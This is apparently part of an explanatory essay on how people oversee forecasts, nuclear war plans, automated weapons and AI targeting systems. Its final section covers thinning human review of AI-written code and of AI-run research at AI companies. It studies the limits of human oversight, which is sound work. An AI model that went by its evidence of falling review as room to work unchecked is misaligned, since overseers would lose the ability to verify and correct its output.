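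The second figure is very poor, but the alternatives were no better. Over the whole period, a simple model that projects inflation from its own past would have made errors about 20% larger than the Bank's at one year ahead, and the average outside forecaster's errors were about 10% larger. Two or three years ahead, the Bank did about as well as either of them. COMPASS on its own would have done slightly better than the Bank at those horizons, but the test used the improved version, which the Bank had built partly from the lessons of the same years. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the recent errors.

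Such comparisons can miss errors that forecasters share, a weakness that also affected the Basel Committee's comparison of banks' risk models. Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 between the errors in the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts and those of outside forecasters. MPC members who had asked the City's economists for a second opinion in 2021 would mostly have heard the same mistake. Those economists did not depend on the Bank for pay or promotion, but they shared much of its information and probably many of its ideas. The error became obvious only because inflation figures came out every month, a kind of test that a nuclear war plan may never get.

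A forecast can miss even when the analysis behind it is sound. The Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect and that the government will do only what it has announced. In February 2021 the Bank therefore had to ignore a widely expected extension of the government's wage subsidies, and it forecast too much unemployment. In their evaluation, the staff also blamed events, attributing about half of the peak inflation error to energy prices and most of the rest to other global causes. This seems fair for 2022, but it does not explain why wage and inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low afterwards. The staff list stronger feedback from inflation to wages as a likely reason. If so, the committee members were right to distrust the models on this point, but their corrections were too small or too late.

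The Bank has also predicted too much unemployment since 2015. Its economists saw the results of their published forecasts throughout that time, so quick feedback evidently does not ensure that anyone corrects a bias. The results also do not directly measure the quality of the committee's decisions, because they show whether inflation exceeded the forecast but not what it would have been with a different interest rate.

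Dhami and colleagues describe AI tools as increasingly embedded in the Bank's analysis, including its statistical work. According to the Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), more than 80% of employees have access to large language models, which the Bank expects to enhance human judgment but not replace it. Forecasts that AI helped to write can be compared with actual inflation like any others, so a serious loss of accuracy should become visible within a few years. But as long as the forecasts stayed good, this comparison would not show whether the economists could still do the work without AI. The Bank may also have fewer experienced people to fall back on, since 446 employees are leaving under a resignation scheme intended to help cut its running costs.

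## Presidents, defence secretaries and the nuclear war plan

Unlike a central bank's forecast, a plan for a large nuclear war has never been tested in practice. In 1960, officers in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which gave each American nuclear bomber and missile a target and a time of arrival. The president had the authority to order an attack and to set the plan's aims. Several presidents found the plan appalling and asked for smaller options, but for about 25 years their requests changed it much less than they believed.

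### How guidance became weapons

In the 1950s several American commands planned their own nuclear strikes, sometimes against the same targets. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who include the heads of the armed services, assigned the planning to a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff. It shared a headquarters with the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls proposing this arrangement so that the Air Force could get a single plan without fighting the Navy for command of its missile submarines.

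SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also directed the planning staff, and SAC officers held most of its posts. They shared the president's wish to deter a Soviet attack, but a longer target list also helped SAC justify a larger budget. The historian William Burr reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) that Power's deputy, Admiral Roy Johnson, later said this had influenced SAC's thinking. Burr works at the National Security Archive, a research institute that gets secret government documents released.

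The first plan began in February 1960, when President Eisenhower approved a mix of military and urban-industrial targets, with at least a 75% chance of getting a weapon to each aim point. The Joint Chiefs turned this into a targeting policy. The Omaha staff then cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, grouped neighbouring installations around 1,060 aim points, and added weapons to each aim point until the chance of delivery was high enough. The Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary approved the result in December. *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes much the same process three decades later, with the defence secretary adding his own guidance between the president's and the Joint Chiefs'.

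The president's guidance was thus the broadest, and the number of weapons emerged only at the end. Eisenhower had set 75% as a minimum, but the staff's plan averaged 85%, which took more weapons. Nobody was responsible for deciding how many weapons the plan should contain, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). The staff found a use for every weapon the services gave them.

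### What Kennedy heard in September 1961

The text of President Kennedy's briefing on the plan survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961). The 14 options it describes differed in how long the forces had to prepare, not in what the United States was trying to destroy. The forces could deliver 1,685 weapons on 1,004 bombers and missiles with almost no warning, and 3,267 weapons on 2,244 bombers and missiles with 14 hours or more to prepare.

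Kennedy could also hold back some strikes, for example on most targets in Eastern Europe, or order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. The Joint Chiefs strongly warned him against using only part of the plan. Later waves of bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy air defences, and nobody could rework the plan quickly once he had given the order. The Soviets might not notice that he had spared their cities, because about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military and many of those were close to cities. Fallout would kill many millions of people anyway.

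These were serious arguments, but several followed from how planners in Omaha had designed the plan. Kennedy could judge that the attack would be enormous and a partial attack would be risky, but he had little basis for judging whether a different plan could have made a smaller attack less risky. The briefing gave him totals and methods, but no reason why a particular installation was essential or needed several weapons.

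His advisers learned more by asking their own questions. In June the Joint Chiefs had prepared a report to answer questions from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was advising the White House. According to Burr's summary, the report estimated that the full force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, or half the population, but would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet long-range attack forces even if the United States struck first. The second figure seems especially useful to a president, since it suggests that a first strike would not have protected the country.

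The plan also had well-informed critics inside the government. The Army, the Navy, two regional commands and Eisenhower's science adviser all thought it excessively destructive. Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that he wanted the Joint Chiefs to make sure that targets were "really destroyed once instead of several times". Burke had his own interest in limiting SAC, but he did not depend on SAC for what he knew about nuclear weapons. General Power was unmoved by the criticism.

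The Kennedy administration had some effect on the plan. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, wanted options that spared cities, and the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance. The next plan took effect in August 1962 with five options, two for striking first and three for retaliation. Most of them held back the attacks on cities. In WGBH's *Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986* (1986), Miller, a retired admiral, disputed the common claim that the early plans offered only a massive strike. Options did exist, but even the smallest used about 1,750 weapons in 1969, the earliest year with a public figure.

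### The 95% rule

*Damage expectancy* is the estimated probability that a target will suffer a specified level of damage. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the 1964 guidance required planners to achieve 95% for the most important targets, Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, and 90% for the others. The first plan had already used 95% for targets that directly threatened the United States.

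Suppose that one weapon has a probability p of destroying its target and that each weapon succeeds or fails independently. The probability that at least one of n weapons succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a p of 0.75, which is purely illustrative, since the real figures were secret and varied between weapons and targets.

| Weapons per target | Chance of destroying it | Expected number destroyed out of 1,000 |
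|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 750 |
| 2 | 94% | 938 |
| 3 | 98% | 984 |

A 95% rule therefore requires three weapons for each target, though a civilian who approved it might have imagined one. A 90% rule requires two. For 1,000 such targets, moving from 90% to 95% would take another 1,000 weapons and destroy about 47 more targets.

A president might have accepted that trade, because each of the 47 could be a missile that would otherwise destroy an American city. He might have refused it because of the cost, the additional deaths or the alarm a larger arsenal would cause in Moscow. Either decision would have been a political judgment, but in the guidance it looked like an engineering tolerance, and a reader would have needed the value of p to see what was at stake.

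Small changes in p also have a large effect on the number of weapons required. If p is 0.78, two weapons are enough to reach 95%, and the plan needs a third fewer weapons. Omaha's planners counted only blast damage, and ignoring fire can make a weapon look less effective than it is. The formula may also exaggerate the benefit of extra weapons, since failures can have a common cause. If the planners have the wrong location for a missile site, the third weapon will probably miss it too.

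The military's own staff had doubts about the rule. *Review of the SIOP Guidance* (1964), which Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent to his colleagues, describes it a little more loosely than the National Security Archive does: 90% was a goal, and 95% was a ceiling that planners could exceed only for targets of the highest priority. Even for those targets, the reviewers questioned whether 95% was an economical use of weapons, and they suggested more specific instructions. They also noted that missiles had turned out to be less reliable than expected when the guidance was written. If the damage goal stays fixed while missiles prove less reliable, planners need more missiles per target, and no president has to approve the increase.

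McNamara later told a biographer that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack in a crisis. This was optimistic, given what the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy about reworking the first plan. McNamara also admitted that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives".

### Orders that did not reach the plan

Richard Nixon received his first briefing on the plan a week after he took office in January 1969. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought its options too large to be credible threats (Burr 2005, *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*). The Joint Chiefs replied that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited Omaha in March 1970, SAC's commander reported that the briefings had gone well and that "certain aspects" of the plan "were deliberately not gone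 into".

Meanwhile the smallest option grew to about 3,200 weapons in 1971, almost twice as many as in 1969, although the two figures may not count quite the same things. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads each, and the planners had more weapons to assign.

Nixon finally signed an order for limited options in January 1974, and his defence secretary issued detailed guidance in April. The resulting plan took effect in early 1976, after Nixon had resigned, and contained no limited strikes. Jimmy Carter's advisers found in 1977 that the military had created only a few limited options. Carter signed a new directive in 1980, and Ronald Reagan soon replaced it with his own.

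Burr concludes that the Omaha staff kept developing the plans without reference to Carter's and Reagan's guidance. An instruction to spare cities had little effect if the staff had also aimed many weapons at military targets in and around them. The strikes that Omaha offered as limited were all large. Burr's main explanation is that no civilians checked whether the plan matched the president's objectives. The distance between Omaha and Washington made this worse, because senior civilians and the planners seldom discussed the plan.

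Much of this account depends on one witness, Franklin Miller, the Pentagon official who later led the reform. Burr relies on a chapter Miller wrote for a general's memoir, and the documents that could confirm it are still classified. In 2007, before that memoir appeared, Burr wrote that limited options had become available in the late 1970s and early 1980s. This was a natural mistake for a historian who had the presidents' directives but not the plan, and the presidents had made it too.

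Secrecy made the gap hard to see. According to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the plan, and fewer understood how the staff converted guidance into weapons. Secrecy also cut the planners off from the officers who decided which weapons to buy, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. The article also reports that strategists in Washington often changed the guidance without asking whether the planners in Omaha could carry it out.

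The planners may also have been right to distrust the idea of a limited nuclear war. In 1973 SAC's commander doubted that the Soviets would recognise an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. Civilian strategists never found a convincing answer, and no evidence could settle the matter, because missile tests and war games could not show how leaders in Moscow would respond when frightened. Tannenwald (2020), in *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, quotes a description of nuclear strategy as an "imaginary science". But the president did not know that the planners disagreed with him. If they had openly told him that his orders made no sense, he could have argued or given way.

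### How civilians got into the target list

Franklin Miller worked on nuclear policy in the Pentagon from early in the Reagan administration. He noticed that SAC's briefings did not contain the limited options that successive defence secretaries had ordered. For decades, he wrote, the military had blocked civilian officials from seeing the target list and the procedures behind it. By the mid-1980s he had assembled a group of analysts and obtained the targeting data with the support of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The group then drafted guidance for a real option to spare cities and for a new set of limited strikes.

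In the data, Miller's colleague Gil Klinger counted 689 weapons aimed within fifty miles of Moscow, according to *The Bomb Still Ticks*, Perkovich's (2020) review of Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb*. Kaplan put the number for Moscow at 500 in NPR's *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America*, perhaps for a smaller area or from memory. He added that the planners had assigned 69 warheads to a single missile-defence site and 17 to an Arctic bomber base usable for only a few months a year.

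Such a result could arise without anyone wanting it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* describes a case from Kaplan in which a factory, a ministry and a railway yard in Moscow were all within range of one weapon, but different people had separate instructions to destroy each one. If each target needs three weapons, separate planning uses nine where three would do. The staff of 1960 had grouped neighbouring installations to avoid this waste. In a plan with thousands of targets, anyone who saw only part of the list probably could not see the duplication.

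A wider review began in 1989. In April 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that the plan had assigned about 12,000 weapons to about 8,500 targets, and that the Pentagon was deleting 1,000 to 2,000 of those targets, possibly more. It was the first large deletion since the start of the nuclear age. The reviewers removed unmanned command posts and reserve airstrips. They also challenged the rules that produced duplication, including the high damage expectancies and the practice of aiming four or more weapons at one important target.

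General George Lee Butler, who took command of SAC that year, promised Congress that he would check every target and every weapon against the president's directives. The "sanity check", as he called it, took three years, but within three months he had concluded that the plan was grotesque and irresponsible, according to Santa Clara University's *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. Butler remembered 12,500 targets, many more than the newspaper reported, and the public record does not explain the difference.

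Sources disagree about who deserves the credit. The Los Angeles Times reported that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review, and quoted a former senior officer who thought the nuclear forces had grown "almost mindlessly". Kaplan credits Miller and his staff. In Kaplan's account, they cut the number of weapons the plan needed from 12,000 to 5,888 without questioning which targets to hit, and the loss of the East European targets then lowered the number to about 3,000.

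The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper also reported that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians had carried out the review. Both the unnamed officer and Miller had reason to favour their own side. But Butler, who could have claimed more of the credit for the military, published Miller's version in his memoir. Miller's group had also found the main faults several years before the review began. The civilians therefore probably discovered most of what was wrong, while Butler and the Joint Chiefs made it much easier to change the plan.

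The end of the Cold War helped them both. About 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern Europe, which Soviet forces were already leaving, and an arms treaty and budget cuts were about to shrink the arsenal anyway. The deletions are therefore weaker evidence of restored civilian control than the limited options that Miller's group drafted in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was still the enemy.

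Miller's group succeeded because it had the raw plan, people who could understand it, several years to work on it and a defence secretary who would insist on answers. Earlier reformers lacked at least one of these. Kissinger had the president's support, but the planners in Omaha chose what to show him, and he wrote "What does this mean?" on a Pentagon memo about the plan. McNamara had the authority and capable analysts, but after 1962 he did not push for further restructuring. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary from 1989, had less technical background than McNamara, but military sources told the Los Angeles Times that he was willing to spend the time needed to understand the issues. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the number of weapons aimed at the Moscow area astonished him, and the planners had revealed it only because Miller demanded it.

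The reform had limits. Miller never found data good enough to include fire in the damage estimates, so he left the blast-only rule in place. The command that replaced SAC in 1992 also regained much of SAC's influence. According to the Nautilus Institute, during the Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy the command used its expertise in war planning to contain proposals for deep cuts.

### Ten minutes

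Even a president with a better plan depends on military advice when deciding whether to use it. After warning of an attack, he would have about ten minutes to grasp the situation, hear the options and choose. Butler took part in monthly drills in which an official played the president over the telephone, and every time the official asked Butler what he recommended. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that giving the president sole authority appears to guarantee civilian control, but that this control becomes precarious if he defers to military expertise.

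Presidents can resist such advice when they have more time and the decision doesn't depend on technical details. Kaplan told NPR that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of Kennedy's advisers, civilian and military, opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy secretly made the trade. The crisis lasted thirteen days, and he could weigh the bargain without knowing how many warheads it would take to destroy a bomber base.

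A president with ten minutes to decide can realistically choose only among options that others have already written, and the most useful of these may be to wait. Until the 1980s, the planners assumed that the president would launch before the enemy's warheads landed, and their plan allowed for nothing else. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity that by 2016 an early launch was still possible but the plan no longer required it.

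## Soldiers approving targets chosen by machines

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Army Patriot missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at something that software had classified as a threat, compared with the ten minutes a president might have to choose from the nuclear war plan. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software estimates what each object is. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator has formal authority in both modes, but in automatic mode doing nothing amounts to approval.

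### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base. Their display had shown it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The Tornado's flight path met the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

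The crew had little other information. The aircraft did not answer their electronic request to identify itself, because its equipment had failed without warning the pilots. The battery lacked the codes for a second form of identification. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. Investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

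The second mistake happened despite a new safeguard. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before any launch. In early April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters then ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare them, not to approve a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries would then fire automatically. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 flying where the false track had placed the missile.

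The software looks reliable or unreliable depending on what one divides by. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. So the share of engagements that hit a friend was

2/11 ≈ 18%

while the share of friendly flights that Patriot shot down was

2/41,000 ≈ 0.005%

Many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the second figure makes the system look somewhat more reliable than it was, but the contrast would remain with far fewer flights. Friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles that even very rare errors made up a large share of the alarms. An operator who had watched the software classify thousands of aircraft correctly had good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust its reports of incoming missiles.

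### How the crews learned to trust it

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. In reviewing Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft, the board criticised the identification equipment, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, and the weak links between air defence systems. It also found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but not conditions where many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more control.

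In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley says the general responsible for air defence training asked him to explain the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to a 2003 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

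Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience developers thought they had met the requirement if there was "a warm body" at the console.

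*Machine Failing* (2024) puts less weight on the crews and blames the way the US military buys software. Contractors design a system to meet fixed requirements, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the design would cost too much. On this view, even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the Patriot software. Hawley largely agrees that the trouble began with decisions made years earlier, so the two accounts differ mainly on how much difference better training could have made.

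Extra time would not have been enough by itself. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes had about four minutes before they shot down an Iranian airliner. Several of them reported that it was descending when it was climbing. *Machine Failing* gives two possible reasons. The ship's combat system may have moved the airliner's track number to another aircraft without alerting anyone, or somebody may have misread the shrinking distance as a falling altitude. In either case, the crew had the right and the time to refuse, but the display did not help them see why they should.

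### What six officers said about Lavender

Patriot crews thought they were about to come under attack. Israeli officers approved strikes in Gaza almost as quickly on people who were at home with their families, according to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). The investigation, conducted with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The description of the review below is their account, which the Israeli military disputes.

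The officers said that a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It looked for people who shared characteristics with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were connected to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the ratings of supposed junior militants without looking at the underlying intelligence.

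One senior officer, called B. in the article, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A separate estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill came afterwards. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

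If this is accurate, the review could catch very few of the mistakes that mattered. Suppose ten of every hundred people marked are not militants. Checking their sex removes any women among the ten and leaves all the men, including a militant's brother who has borrowed his phone. The earlier sample was a better check because somebody compared the program's output with other intelligence. With 300 cases, it would have put the true accuracy between roughly 87% and 93%. But it measured accuracy only at the cut-off rating then in use, and B. said the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when targets ran short. Accuracy was probably worse on those days.

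Oversight of individual names would then have been close to nominal, but people kept considerable authority over the policy. Commanders chose the cut-off and, according to two of the officers, decided that killing 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant was acceptable. Commanders also created the time pressure, and B. said they kept shouting for more targets. An army can usually postpone bombing a house, whereas a Patriot crew has to decide before an incoming missile arrives.

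Some officers defended the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought junior militants were not worth an analyst's time. Aghion and Tirole would recognise both arguments for deference, but both leave out the families in the houses, who suffered from the errors and had no say in how many were acceptable.

### The Israeli military's denial

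In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the "system" in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

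Part of the army's statement is compatible with the officers' account, because analysts under pressure can ignore a rule. The statement sets out what the directives require but gives no figures for how long analysts took. However, the officers say the software predicts who is a militant, and the army denies it. A 2023 lecture counts against the denial. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also said that people made the final decisions.

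Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to generate targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Neither point confirms the 20-second reviews or the 10% error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. The evidence that Israel used software to find targets is therefore strong, but the evidence about how officers reviewed those targets comes from a few insiders whose accounts broadly agree.

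### The United States in the Iran war

By 2026 the United States was also using AI to select targets on a large scale. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a long-term official programme in March, and that the system supported almost all of roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

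*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds, but this figure shouldn't be read as the time per approval, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. The strike rate also doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

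Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them might not be able to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised a similar worry at a Washington hearing in September. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the software finds targets efficiently but does not address whether hitting more of them will win the war, and that leaders had confused the two. A person could carefully check every target on Maven's list without ever considering that question.

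There is less evidence on whether AI targeting increases civilian harm. A strike on a school in Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but his opinion does not establish that software picked the school. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The increase alone does not show that AI caused it, because other things can change at the same time, such as how freely commanders may strike.

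The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for a review and does not say what evidence the reviewer must see. The directive covers weapons, and software that lists targets for people to approve is not obviously a weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Hudson complains that no rule requires the military, after a strike causes grave civilian harm, to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

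The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations. This advice is sensible, but analysts can follow it only if they have some way to tell which recommendations are doubtful.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Experiments can separate trust in a machine from the other pressures of war, because the researchers know the right answers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed people images of enemies and civilians, asked them to identify one as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire, and then gave them a robot's randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to little better than chance. Trained soldiers might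 do better than these volunteers did in a simulation, but the Patriot crews' training made them more likely to defer to the machine.

In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a larger study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a person. (This Horowitz is a political scientist, not the inspector general who investigated the surveillance applications.) Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds in armies, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and on whether the researchers had described the AI as highly tested.

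Rejecting good advice is a well-documented error too. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The forecasts were civilian and low-stakes, but something similar happened with the Patriot missile system.

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to get permission. Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications but did not lengthen their training much. Hawley still favours automatic firing against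 a large missile attack, in which operators who checked each target could not keep up.

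## Who checks AI-written code and research in 2026

Software engineers also approve work that machines produce, usually with more time than a Patriot crew has. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague normally reads before it merges into the main code. The colleague can ask questions, demand corrections or reject the change. At the leading AI companies, an AI system now writes most of these changes, so the programmer who submits one is often reviewing the AI's work too.

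### Code and experiments at the AI companies

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

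Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was probably false on a straightforward reading, although he had said it had come true. The newer figure is more carefully defined, since it covers only code merged into production.

Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, as saying he had submitted 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. If he did nothing else for eight hours, he had less than 18 minutes for each of the 27, including the time to explain what he wanted. That may be plenty for small changes. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon said he no longer writes any code.

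Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it merges. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs.

Human review has not kept pace, and Anthropic calls it a new bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much with the same care. In its account, Anthropic does not say how many changes people still read or how long they spend reading them.

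In research, people mostly choose the question and judge the answer. In one project from April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people could not have learned this from the score alone.

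Some of the evidence that Claude's work is good relies on Claude's own judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, asked its models what they would have done next, and had another copy of Claude compare their answers with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the best model's answer 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time, which is reassuring because it shows that the judge does not always favour the models. Kwa (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated from Anthropic's code figures that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, and noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

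One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark, but it describes a problem that counts of merged code would not show.

### A firm that doubled its pull requests

The best figures on code review come from a mid-sized software firm that does not build frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer decided to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

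| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The firm's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which implies roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes. The same arithmetic implies that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so the reviewers were doing more work but still falling behind.

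Reviewers who did look at AI-written changes seem to have taken them seriously. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern across 718 firms, where reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often after the firms adopted coding agents. The main weakness at the firm He and colleagues studied was therefore the growing number of changes that reviewers approved without comment or never saw.

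### What an unchanged reversal rate can show

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another change, called a revert. At the firm, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests while human review was declining. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is fairly good evidence. If reviewers had been stopping many changes that would have visibly broken the product, and nobody had replaced them, reverts should have risen.

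The flat rate has several possible explanations, though. The AI-written code may have been better than the code it replaced, or the automated reviewer may have caught the bugs that people used to catch. Human reviewers may also have caught few serious bugs, in which case ending their reviews made little difference.

A more worrying possibility is that the faults reviewers used to catch seldom lead to a revert. A change can work and still make the program harder to understand, or contain a security hole that nobody finds for two years. By the time someone finds a fault, other code may depend on the change, so patching it is easier than reverting it. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

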